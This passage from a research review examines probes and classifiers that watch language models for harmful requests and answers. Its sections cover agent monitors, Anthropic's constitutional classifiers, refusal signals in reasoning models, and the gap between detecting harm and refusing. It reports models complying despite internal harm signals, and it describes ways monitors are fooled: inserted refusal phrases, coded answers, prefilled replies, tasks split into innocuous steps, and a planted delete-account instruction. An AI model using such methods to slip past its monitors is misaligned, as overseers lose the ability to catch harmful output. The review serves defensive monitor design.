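Most direct questions had positive values, which are on the refusal side. Role descriptions moved them slightly towards the boundary, and concrete tasks moved them well across it. This suggests the model was not close to refusing the tasks. But a task such as "find the symptoms of this disorder" may be harmless by itself, even if the planner derived it from a harmful question, so some of these answers may not be failures of refusal.

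The team then applied both probes at successive stages of the agent's work. The harmfulness readings were near neutral at the web-search stage and fluctuated around the boundary at the research stage. At the writing stage, they were consistently on the harmful side, while the refusal readings stayed on the non-refusal side. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm by the time it writes the report but does not refuse.

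The labels weaken this conclusion. In the training data, harmful questions are labelled harmful if they were answered and harmless if they were refused. The harmfulness probe can therefore lower its score when it detects a refusal, so high harm scores will tend to coincide with low refusal scores. The harmful examples also contained helpful answers, which resemble a half-finished report. The probe may therefore have detected that the agent was producing harmful text, which is useful for a monitor, rather than that the original request was harmful. Training a probe on the requests alone, with refused and answered harmful requests in the same class, would be a clearer test.

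In a steering experiment that supports the refusal probe, subtracting the refusal direction from the activations raised the rate of harmful answers from 8% to 32%. This shows that the direction affects refusal, but not that the agent's roles weaken refusal by the same mechanism. The 8% baseline is also hard to reconcile with the 42% that the team reports for the full agent on the same prompts.

A separate comparison shows that roles explain only part of the failure. By the judge's scoring, the model answered 7% of the requests without a role, 16% with a role description, 19% when it also had web access, and 23% when long examples were added. The full agent answered 42%, so splitting the work into many steps seems to weaken refusal further. The 7% conflicts with the judge's 0% elsewhere in the paper, but the increase is large from either baseline.

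### Stopping an agent partway through

Chen and colleagues also used the harmfulness probe as a monitor. It reads the activations at the end of each stage and flags the stage if the score before the sigmoid is above 1.5, a probability of about 0.82. After six flags, the system stops the agent, discards the report and refuses. With the monitor, the share of harmful requests that the agent answered fell from 42% to 5% on the 313 prompts and from 35% to 4% on JailbreakBench.

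The team gives no false-alarm rate and acknowledges that the monitor may stop harmless research. The risk depends steeply on the rate for individual stages. Suppose a harmless investigation has 30 stages and the probe flags each one independently with probability $p$. The chance of reaching six flags is:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = \sum_{k=6}^{30} \binom{30}{k} p^k (1-p)^{30-k}$$

This is 0.3% if $p$ is 5%, 7% if $p$ is 10% and 57% if $p$ is 20%. Flags on a sensitive but legitimate topic would also tend to cluster, which would raise the risk for researchers in fields such as toxicology. The false-alarm rate that matters for an agent is therefore the share of harmless tasks the monitor stops, and the builder should measure it on long tasks about sensitive subjects.

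### Can a probe know what an agent is allowed to do?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, object to the whole approach of judging an agent's actions from text. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them. Deleting a user's account is harmful only if nobody with the right to do so has asked for it. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority that the user granted, the action goes too far when:

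$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

They argue that $A$ does not appear in the model's input, so training on inputs and outputs cannot teach the model to respect it. They make this argument about safety training, but it applies equally to probes. Suppose an administrator and a trainee both write "Delete the inactive accounts", and the rest of the input is the same. The activations are then identical, so every probe gives both requests the same score, even if only one is authorised.

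Refusal rates can't reveal this kind of failure either. An agent asked to tidy one folder might use a tool with access to the whole account. It completes the task, writes nothing harmful and has no reason to refuse, but it has used more authority than it needed. In a study that Li and Zhao cite, agents used no more authority than they needed throughout the task on under 15% of ordinary requests.

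Li and Zhao propose a check outside the model that compares each proposed action with a list of permissions. This is clearly a better way than a probe to enforce permissions that someone has written down. But the claim that authority is always missing from the input is too strong. A developer can state a user's permissions in the system prompt, and chat templates usually mark whether text came from the user or from a tool. In their opening example, a retrieved document contains a hidden instruction to delete an account. The original model refused it, while a version trained to resist such attacks obeyed 78% of the time across similar cases. The original model's input must therefore have contained enough information to justify a refusal. Li and Zhao list as an open problem how much authority a system can infer and how much someone must declare.

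The best reply to the objection is that permission checks miss a different kind of harm. A person may have every right to use their own computer and still ask an agent to write malware on it. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence in a small comparison with AgentSpec, a tool that checks each action against hand-written rules about authorised targets. On harmful tasks split into permissible steps, AgentSpec never raised an alarm, and 80% to 100% of attacks went ahead without a refusal. DART, set to stop the agent at any alarm, stopped them all. On attacks that tried to make an agent act on unauthorised targets in a workplace chat system, the result was reversed. AgentSpec stopped every attack, while DART let through half of them on one model and 30% on another. (AgentSpec also blocked so many legitimate actions on two models that they completed only 40% and 10% of their harmless tasks.)

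The objection limits what a probe can do for an agent, but the probe can still screen for harmful goals and planted instructions while a separate check enforces permissions. A builder who hopes the probe will also detect missing authority can test it on pairs of inputs that contain the same request but different permissions in the system prompt. For example, one version could allow the user to delete test accounts, and the other only to view them. If the probe's score barely changes between the two, it isn't using the stated permissions, and only the separate check can enforce them.

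## Reading the request or reading the answer as it is written

Most of the probes so far read the request before the model writes anything. These request probes have to infer from the user's words what a harmful answer would contain. An answer probe reads the activations on each token the model generates, so it can detect harmful content directly, but only after the model has started to write it.

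The two kinds of probe also measure different things. If a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, a request probe should give a high score and an answer probe a low one, because the refusal contains nothing harmful. A perfect answer probe would flag only the cases where the model complied with a harmful request, but it could not show whether the model had represented the request as harmful before it answered.

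### Which changes each probe should survive

An answer probe has an advantage over a request probe when the user disguises the request but the model answers plainly, and the reverse is true when only the answer is disguised. The table shows the results expected from how each probe works.

| Change | Request probe | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as a story or code task | May miss it, because the request shows little sign of harm | Should catch it if the answer is openly harmful |
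| Short request inside a very long input | May miss it if pooling dilutes the signal | Less affected, because answers are usually much shorter than such inputs |
| Attacker writes the first words of the reply | Unaffected, because the activations on the request stay the same | Should catch it once harmful content appears |
| Request and answer both in a rare language | May miss it if the harm signal is weak in that language | May miss it for the same reason |
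| Plain request, answer in code words | Unaffected, unless the instructions for the code hide the request | May miss it, because the answer looks harmless |

An answer probe has one advantage over a text filter on coded answers. A filter that sees only the answer lacks the request that explains the code words. The model has that request in its context as it writes, so its activations on the answer can reflect what the code words mean.

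There is little reliable evidence about the third row. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that a probe on the first generated tokens stopped such attacks, but Mitra later withdrew the experimental results because of errors in the evaluation code.

Some detectors fall between the two kinds. *ForeSight* reads the activations at the first generated token and predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful. It can therefore stop an answer almost as soon as it starts, but it has to infer most of what the answer will say.

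*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector called SIREN on both requests and answers. SIREN averages each layer's activations over the text, picks out the values most useful for detecting harm, and passes them to a small neural network. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average F1 score over seven benchmarks was 86.3, compared with 77.0 for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from the same model. SIREN had trained on other examples from those benchmarks, which probably helped it. But it also outperformed the guard models on a benchmark of reasoning and answers that was not in its training data.

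The team then ran SIREN on unfinished answers by averaging over the tokens written so far. It beat a version of Qwen3Guard designed for this task, even though SIREN was trained only on complete texts. A long harmless opening could still dilute the signal from later harm, as with any mean-pooled probe.

### Anthropic's probes on the request

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published the most detailed work on using probes to protect a deployed model. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check requests and answers. This increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

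*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that reuse the protected model's activations to reduce compute. They read only the request. The team chose requests because they contain most of the tokens a deployed model processes, and because the classifier and the model then read the same text.

They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. The training data included jailbreak templates, ciphers and several languages. They tested on about 4,000 dangerous questions altered in familiar and new ways, and on 2,500 prompts that attackers had used to get harmful answers from another Claude model. They compared three kinds of probe, a classifier made by retraining only the model's last layer, and separate classifiers of several sizes.

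| Classifier | Added cost, as a share of the protected model's | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | about 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | about 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | about 4% | Similar to the one costing 25% |

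The costs are illustrative because the real costs depend on confidential details of the model. The detection comparison uses the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, which gives more weight to strict thresholds than ordinary AUROC does.

The moving-average and mean-pooled probes differ only in pooling, so the gap between their results again shows that mean pooling misses short harmful passages. The team used the moving-average probe or the retrained layer to decide which prompts a full-sized classifier should check, which cut compute by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy.

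The people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts did not know about these classifiers and were attacking a different model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do worse against someone who targets them directly. As in the two-stage Gemini system, an attack that gets a low score from the first stage never reaches the stronger classifier.

### Judging the answer together with the request

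*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the request and answer together. The first system's answer classifier did not see the request, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on a code defined in the request. Disguising an answer also has a drawback for the attacker, because the model becomes less accurate. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

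The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the request as context. This increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%, so the team looked for a probe that could do most of the checking.

A probe on unfinished answers is harder to train than a probe on requests because each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would label every token of that paragraph harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give the paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

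The team made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over a rolling window of 16 tokens. They also gave more weight in training to the places where the averaged score is highest. With $z_t$ for the score before the sigmoid at token $t$, $y$ for the label of the exchange and $\ell$ for the usual penalty for a wrong probability (cross-entropy), the loss is:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar{z}_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big)$$

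Suppose a harmful exchange has 180 positions that score −3 and 20 that score 3. If all positions count equally, the harmless ones together get 90% of the total weight and the loss is 2.75, so training would push their scores up. With the new weights, the 20 harmful positions get 98% of the total and the loss is 0.11, so the probe can keep treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weights make one confident false alarm raise the loss sharply, which fits how the system is used, since a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

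The probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together, and in use it replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, which needs less memory. The team tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses much more compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

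The 1.4% figure may be too low because the team counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even if the model had already written part of the harmful answer.

### The production system

The final system runs the probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

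$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A high probe score therefore leads to a second check instead of an immediate refusal, and the score still counts in the final decision. Keeping it helps because the probe's errors overlap less with the separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors overlap with each other. In the two-stage Gemini system, by contrast, the probe can flag the most suspicious inputs without a second check.

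The team tested the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. At most 0.05% of exchanges were false alarms, since some of the refused ones may have been harmful.

The team also paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

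| System | Cost relative to the first row | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. That agrees with the table, since 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

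The new system reduces refusals by less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in their own tests. The new system refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions without a probe.

The gain in robustness is also uncertain because the team found few serious attacks. If the first and last systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in favour of the last one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. Still, nobody found a single attack that got the last system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. The evidence supports the claim that a probe can replace most of the compute-heavy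 checks without an obvious loss of protection.

These results cover one area of harm, and the team does not break them down by whether Claude itself would have refused.

### A refusal score that drops at the end of the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer, which gives a probe many more tokens to read. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracks a probe's score through this reasoning. The probe measures expected refusal, not harm.

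The probe was trained on 256 examples, using the last layer's activation at the final token before the answer. In the positive examples the model refused a harmful AdvBench request, and in the negative examples it answered a harmless request. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. It was then applied to every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning.

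In models that often gave harmful answers, the score for harmful requests rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the reasoning and open the answer. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in related models with better safety training. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues call the drop the "refusal cliff" and conclude that the less safe models recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse, but then suppress the refusal.

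The drop is the most reliable part of the result because it occurs where the probe was trained and matches what the models did next. The high stretch before it is harder to interpret because the probe was not trained at those positions. Every refused example was also harmful and every answered one harmless, so the probe may have reflected the dangerous subject during the reasoning and the coming answer only at the closing markers, in which case the model never dropped an intention to refuse.

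The drop also does not show that the model stopped representing the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal score while the harm score stays high. Running the same tokens through a harmfulness probe that does not depend on refusal would show whether that happens here.

Yin and colleagues also looked for the cause. When they cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing markers early, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often, which suggests that the reasoning itself contributes to the failure. They then ran each attention head's output at the drop through the probe and found a small number of heads that lowered the score. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%.

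The fall in harmful answers is better evidence than any rise in the refusal score, because the team chose the heads using the same probe that produces the score. But they didn't test whether the altered models also refused more harmless requests. They note that disabling many heads can make a model's output collapse into nonsense. This would also reduce the number of harmful answers.

As a more practical repair, the team fine-tuned the models on safety examples where the refusal score fell most from its earlier high level to its final value. They kept the top 700 of about 40,000 examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers.

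| Training examples | Llama-8B, plain requests | Qwen-7B, plain requests | Llama-8B, jailbreaks | Qwen-7B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a guard model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples gave most of the benefit of the full set, although the full set was better in every column. This shows that a little safety training can repair much of the failure in these models. The result is weaker evidence that the drop identifies the best examples, because there was no comparison with 700 examples chosen at random.

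### When the opening sentence decides

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) looked for the decision about whether to refuse in the reasoning text instead of the activations. The researchers generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

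They then took 32 prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the chain. They kept the first sentence of a chain and let the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The first sentence often determined the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one.

For a request about identity theft, one chain of thought began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", and all 15 continuations refused. Another began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and nearly all of its continuations complied, with an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. The topic is almost the same, but in the second sentence the model treats the request as its own problem to solve. The two openings had similar effects on a Qwen model trained on output from the same larger model.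 In GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, the outcome settled more gradually.

These results seem to conflict with the late drop, since both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. If the first sentence commits the model to complying, a score that measures expected refusal should fall then, not hundreds of tokens later. The studies used different prompts, and the 32 here were unusual by design, so both could be right. But the conflict is another reason to doubt that the high scores before the drop measure an intention to refuse. Running the refusal probe on chains with these two openings would test this. If both chains get equally high scores until the closing markers, the probe is not tracking the decision during the reasoning.

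The same request can lead to a refusal in one attempt and a harmful answer in the next. A monitor that probes only the request gives both attempts the same score, so distinguishing them requires a probe that reads the reasoning or the answer.

### Refusal phrases that make a harmful answer look safe

Detectors that read the answer can learn shortcuts too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. They added a phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to harmful answers, left the rest unchanged, and counted how often a guard that had flagged the original answer classified the new one as harmless.

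| Guard model | Changed by at least one of three refusal phrases | Changed by at least one of three other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 harmful answers, including those the guard missed in their original form. WildGuard flagged only 67.4% of the originals, so adding a refusal phrase at the beginning reversed its classification of more than half of the answers it had flagged.

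The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "harmless", so a guard could learn that refusal language means a safe answer. The two Nemotron guards were trained on more varied safe answers, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help. Refusal phrases affected them little more than the control phrases did. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

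Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by finding and disabling the parts of each guard that contributed to it. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while overall accuracy on unaltered answers hardly changed.

The study tested text classifiers, not probes, but training an answer probe on refusals and harmful answers would encourage the same reliance on refusal language. The problem can also arise when no one inserts a refusal phrase, because some jailbroken models begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. A builder can add these mixed answers to the training data with the label "harmful", along with harmless answers that contain no refusal language. The test set should include separate mixed answers with the phrase at the beginning, middle and end, because some guards were most vulnerable when it came at the end.

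### Choosing and combining the two

A request probe is better when the system has to act before the model writes anything, for example to send a request to a more cautious model. It is also the right one for measuring the detection-refusal gap, because its reading does not depend on what the model later writes. An answer probe is better when the main risk is disguised requests, or when many users ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons and only certain details are dangerous.

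An answer probe has to act quickly to be useful, so its builder should measure how many harmful tokens the model writes before the alarm, as well as whether an alarm occurs. If the delay is usually under 50 tokens, the system can withhold the latest 50 tokens from the user. For an agent, the probe can check a proposed command before the system runs it.

Using both probes helps most when they miss different attacks. Suppose the request probe misses 40% of harmful exchanges and the answer probe misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 8%. If the answer probe misses only exchanges that the request probe also misses, both miss 20%, and adding the request probe catches nothing more. False alarms can also add up. If each probe flags 0.5% of harmless exchanges, a system that flags an exchange when either probe does could flag up to 1% of them.

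A better system treats a high request score as a reason to monitor the answer more closely. The system can lower the answer probe's threshold for that exchange, or add the two scores with weights chosen on separate validation data. A harmless question about toxicology then gets a normal answer unless the answer itself becomes suspicious. If the combined score is high, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer together before the system refuses. A low request score should never switch off the answer probe, because the probe is most needed when a request is well disguised.

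## Working out what a gap between detection and refusal shows about safety training

When a probe flags harmful requests that the model answers, the right change to safety training depends on why the model answered them. This gap can have several causes, so the developer needs tests to tell them apart.

The builder should first check the replies and set aside any that are neither refusals nor harmful help. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful. Of these, 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% declined because of the language or failed to give a usable answer. Counting the second group as refusals makes safety training look better than it is, and counting them as harmful answers inflates the gap.

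### Five explanations and their tests

| Why the model seems to answer harm it detected | Main test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads wording | Hard negatives | The probe flags closely matched harmless prompts about as often |
| The model has no usable representation of the harm | Asking the model directly | The model calls the request harmless, and a probe retrained on similar requests also fails |
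| The representation is weak or shifted | Recalibration | Resetting the threshold recovers many missed requests |
| The representation is present but not used | Steering and ablation | Harm scores match those of refused requests, and adding the refusal direction restores refusals while adding the harmfulness direction does not |
| A later step reverses an early decision to refuse | Layer-by-layer readings | The refusal score rises and then falls, and disabling the components that lower it restores refusals |

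The test for wording comes first because the other tests rely on the probe's scores. Besides using hard negatives and a word-count classifier, the probe's builder can train the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model. That copy has learned nothing about harm, so a high AUROC must come from the text itself.

A linear probe can fail even when the model represents harm, because the information may be in a form the probe can't detect. The builder can describe the request to the model in a fresh conversation and ask whether it is harmful. If the model classifies both the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts correctly, it can tell them apart. But the question itself may prompt the model to consider harm, so a correct answer does not show that the model considered harm when it replied to the original request.

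Resetting the threshold can recover some requests even when the signal is weak, so the builder also needs to check whether AUROC on hard negatives has fallen.

Steering then tests the link between the harmfulness signal and refusal. If adding the harmfulness direction restores refusals on the answered requests, the link still works and the signal was probably too weak to trigger it. If only the refusal direction restores them, the link has probably failed. Both experiments need matched harmless requests as a control, since adding either direction can make a model refuse almost anything. The few-shot gate's results for Qwen in Amharic, where many flagged prompts still got no refusal after steering, are consistent with a failed link, though some of those replies may have been gibberish. Ablation can also test the link. If removing the harmfulness direction hardly lowers refusals on requests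 that the model normally declines, those refusals do not depend on what the probe reads.

To test for a reversal, the builder needs to read a probe for expected refusal after each layer and at each token up to the start of the answer. A score that stays low throughout means the model never moved towards refusing. The late drop in some reasoning models' refusal scores would count as a reversal only if the earlier high scores measured an intention to refuse. Requests in the same test set can fail for different reasons, so the builder needs to sort the results request by request.

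### A worked example

Suppose a builder gives a model 1,000 harmful prompts. The model refuses 400 and answers 600. One probe flags 700 of the prompts, and a stricter probe flags 450.

| | First probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 380 | 340 |
| Flagged and answered | 320 | 110 |
| Missed and refused | 20 | 60 |
| Missed and answered | 280 | 490 |
| Share of the 600 failures that the probe flagged | 53% | 18% |

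The model's replies are identical in both columns. A builder might conclude from the first probe that the model detects most of the harm and fails to act, or from the stricter probe that it misses most of the harm. To support either conclusion, the builder would need to know how often each probe flags similar harmless prompts.

Suppose the first probe flags 45% of closely matched harmless prompts and the stricter one flags 5%. Let $d$ be the share of answered harmful requests that a probe flags, $f$ the share of matched harmless prompts it flags, and $q$ the share of answered requests whose harm the model really detected. If the probe flags all the detected requests, and flags the others as often as harmless prompts, then:

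$$d = q + (1-q)f, \qquad q = \frac{d-f}{1-f}$$

For the first probe, $q$ is $(0.533 - 0.45)/0.55$, or 15%. For the stricter probe, it is $(0.183 - 0.05)/0.95$, or 14%. Although the probes' raw flag rates differ widely, both corrected estimates suggest that the model detected harm in about 90 of the 600 requests it answered. The estimate is rough because a strict threshold can miss harm that the model did detect, which would make the true share higher. Still, the correction shows why a detection-refusal gap means little without a false-alarm rate on hard negatives.

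### Harm signals that do not lead to refusal

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found a gap of this kind while studying models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. Skipping layers weakened refusals. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 8.3% of the prompts, and FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of it, did so for 41.7%. Most of this increase came from skipping layers while the model read the prompt, since restoring them only at that stage lowered the rate to 9.6%, whereas restoring them only while it wrote the answer lowered the rate to 36.4%.

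To test whether the model had detected the harm, the researchers trained a separate linear probe at each layer on the final input token. AUROC reached 0.946 at layer 16. At layer 20, 62 of 200 harmful prompts (31%) had a positive "danger margin", which places them on the harmful side of the probe's boundary, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Calculating this gap as a share of failures would require the total number of harmful answers, and correcting it for false alarms would require the probe's results on matched harmless prompts.

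Li and Harris then changed whether the model ran or skipped a single later layer while reading the prompt. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. The probe at layer 16 had scored the request as clearly harmful. Six refusals turned into harmful answers in this way, while 170 stayed the same. Running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

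These results show that later layers can determine whether the model refuses after a harm signal is present, though single layers rarely did. The results are more consistent with the model failing to use its representation of harm than with a later layer reversing a refusal. Skipping a layer that helps produce a refusal removes part of the refusal mechanism, whereas in a reversal a layer would cancel a refusal that had already formed.

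In their transfer experiment, Li and Harris tested whether a harmful request's activation could cause a refusal in a harmless conversation. The harmless prompt asked for a tutorial teaching developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities, and the harmful one asked how attackers could exploit them. Li and Harris took the layer 16 activation at the final token of the harmful prompt and put it in the same place in the harmless run, keeping everything else the same.

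Before the intervention, the model wrote the tutorial. Afterwards, it began by saying that it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then offered to outline how developers could fix the vulnerabilities. Replacing the activation with itself left the answer unchanged, and a random vector of the same length did not produce the refusal-like opening. The activation therefore carried something that encouraged refusal without changing the task. But the test used only one pair of prompts, the model still helped, and the activation could have carried information about an expected refusal as well as about harm.

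### Asking models whether they will refuse

Asking a model whether it would refuse a request requires no access to its activations, so outside researchers can do this with closed models. Gondil (2026, *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. The table shows how often the predictions were right, grouped by how often the model refused the different versions of a request.

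| Correct predictions | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Refused 20–40% of the time | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Refused 60–80% of the time | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Refused 80–100% of the time | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

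Predictions were much less accurate for requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a model whose behaviour varies between attempts cannot always predict the outcome of a single attempt.

The direction of the errors matters more for the detection-refusal gap. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then answered 60 times, and made the opposite mistake only 3 times. GPT-5.2's errors were balanced, at 45 and 55. Sonnet 4's errors look like cases where it detected a problem and answered anyway. Its error rate was highest, at 20.7%, on requests that Gondil had classed as "likely harmful". However, some of those requests may have deserved an answer, and asking a model whether it would refuse may make it more cautious.

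Llama's predictions had a calibration problem. Gondil measured how well each model separated requests it would refuse from those it would answer with:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here a hit is a refusal that the model predicted, a false alarm is a predicted refusal that did not happen, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. Llama scored 3.29, about the same as Sonnet 4.5 (3.25), but its predictions were correct far less often because it predicted refusal too readily. A builder who asks a model directly should therefore include harmless requests and check for this bias, just as they would with a probe.

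Predicting a refusal is also different from judging harm, so the builder should ask the model both "Is this request harmful?" and "Would you refuse it?" If the model says the request is harmful but that it wouldn't refuse, its policy is permissive. If it says the request is harmful and that it would refuse, but then complies, it has failed to follow its own prediction.

### How harmfulness directions change during training

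Tests on a finished model cannot show which stage of training produced its harm signal, so Maruyama and Pace tested 39 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. At each checkpoint, they built harmfulness directions for seven categories from BeaverTails, using Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts. They used layer 15 throughout, which had worked best in the finished model.

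The usual test gave an AUROC of about 0.9 even at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything. A randomly initialised model still gives each token its own vector, so a direction can pick out words that mostly appear in harmful prompts. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy.

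Maruyama and Pace also used the "cleaned" prompts from *False Sense of Security*, which keep the structure of harmful requests but replace the harmful content. With these as the harmless class, AUROC started near chance and generally rose during training. This is the better evidence that the model learned something about harm. When they also paraphrased the harmless prompts, early AUROC went up again because the two classes now differed in style.

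The directions changed most between the base model at the end of pretraining and the first version after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. In an earlier draft, which the forum's automated filter rejected, Maruyama and Pace also report that directions from about step 80,000 of pretraining onward could still separate harmful from harmless prompts in the finished model. This suggests that later training adapts an existing distinction instead of creating a new one. But this test used the easy prompts, so the directions may have worked partly because they were sensitive to wording.

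Steering gives some evidence about when the directions begin to affect behaviour. The team added directions from six checkpoints to the finished model, which refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless questions without steering. The earliest directions made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly, and those from after fine-tuning raised it sharply. Later directions may work better partly because they come from checkpoints whose activations are more like the finished model's. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction would be a fairer test of whether training had strengthened the link between the direction and refusal.

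### What safety training adds

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured harm detection and support for refusal separately in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For detection, they trained linear probes on what each attention or MLP module adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they converted the activation at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. With $z_k(h)$ for the score that activation $h$ gives to token $k$, $\mathcal{R}$ for a set of refusal words and $\mathcal{C}$ for a set of compliance words, support for refusal is:

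$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A module's contribution is the change in this value when the model adds the module's output. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word by about 2.7. Weng and colleagues subtracted each module's average contribution on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, so a module that raised the odds of refusal equally on every prompt would score zero.

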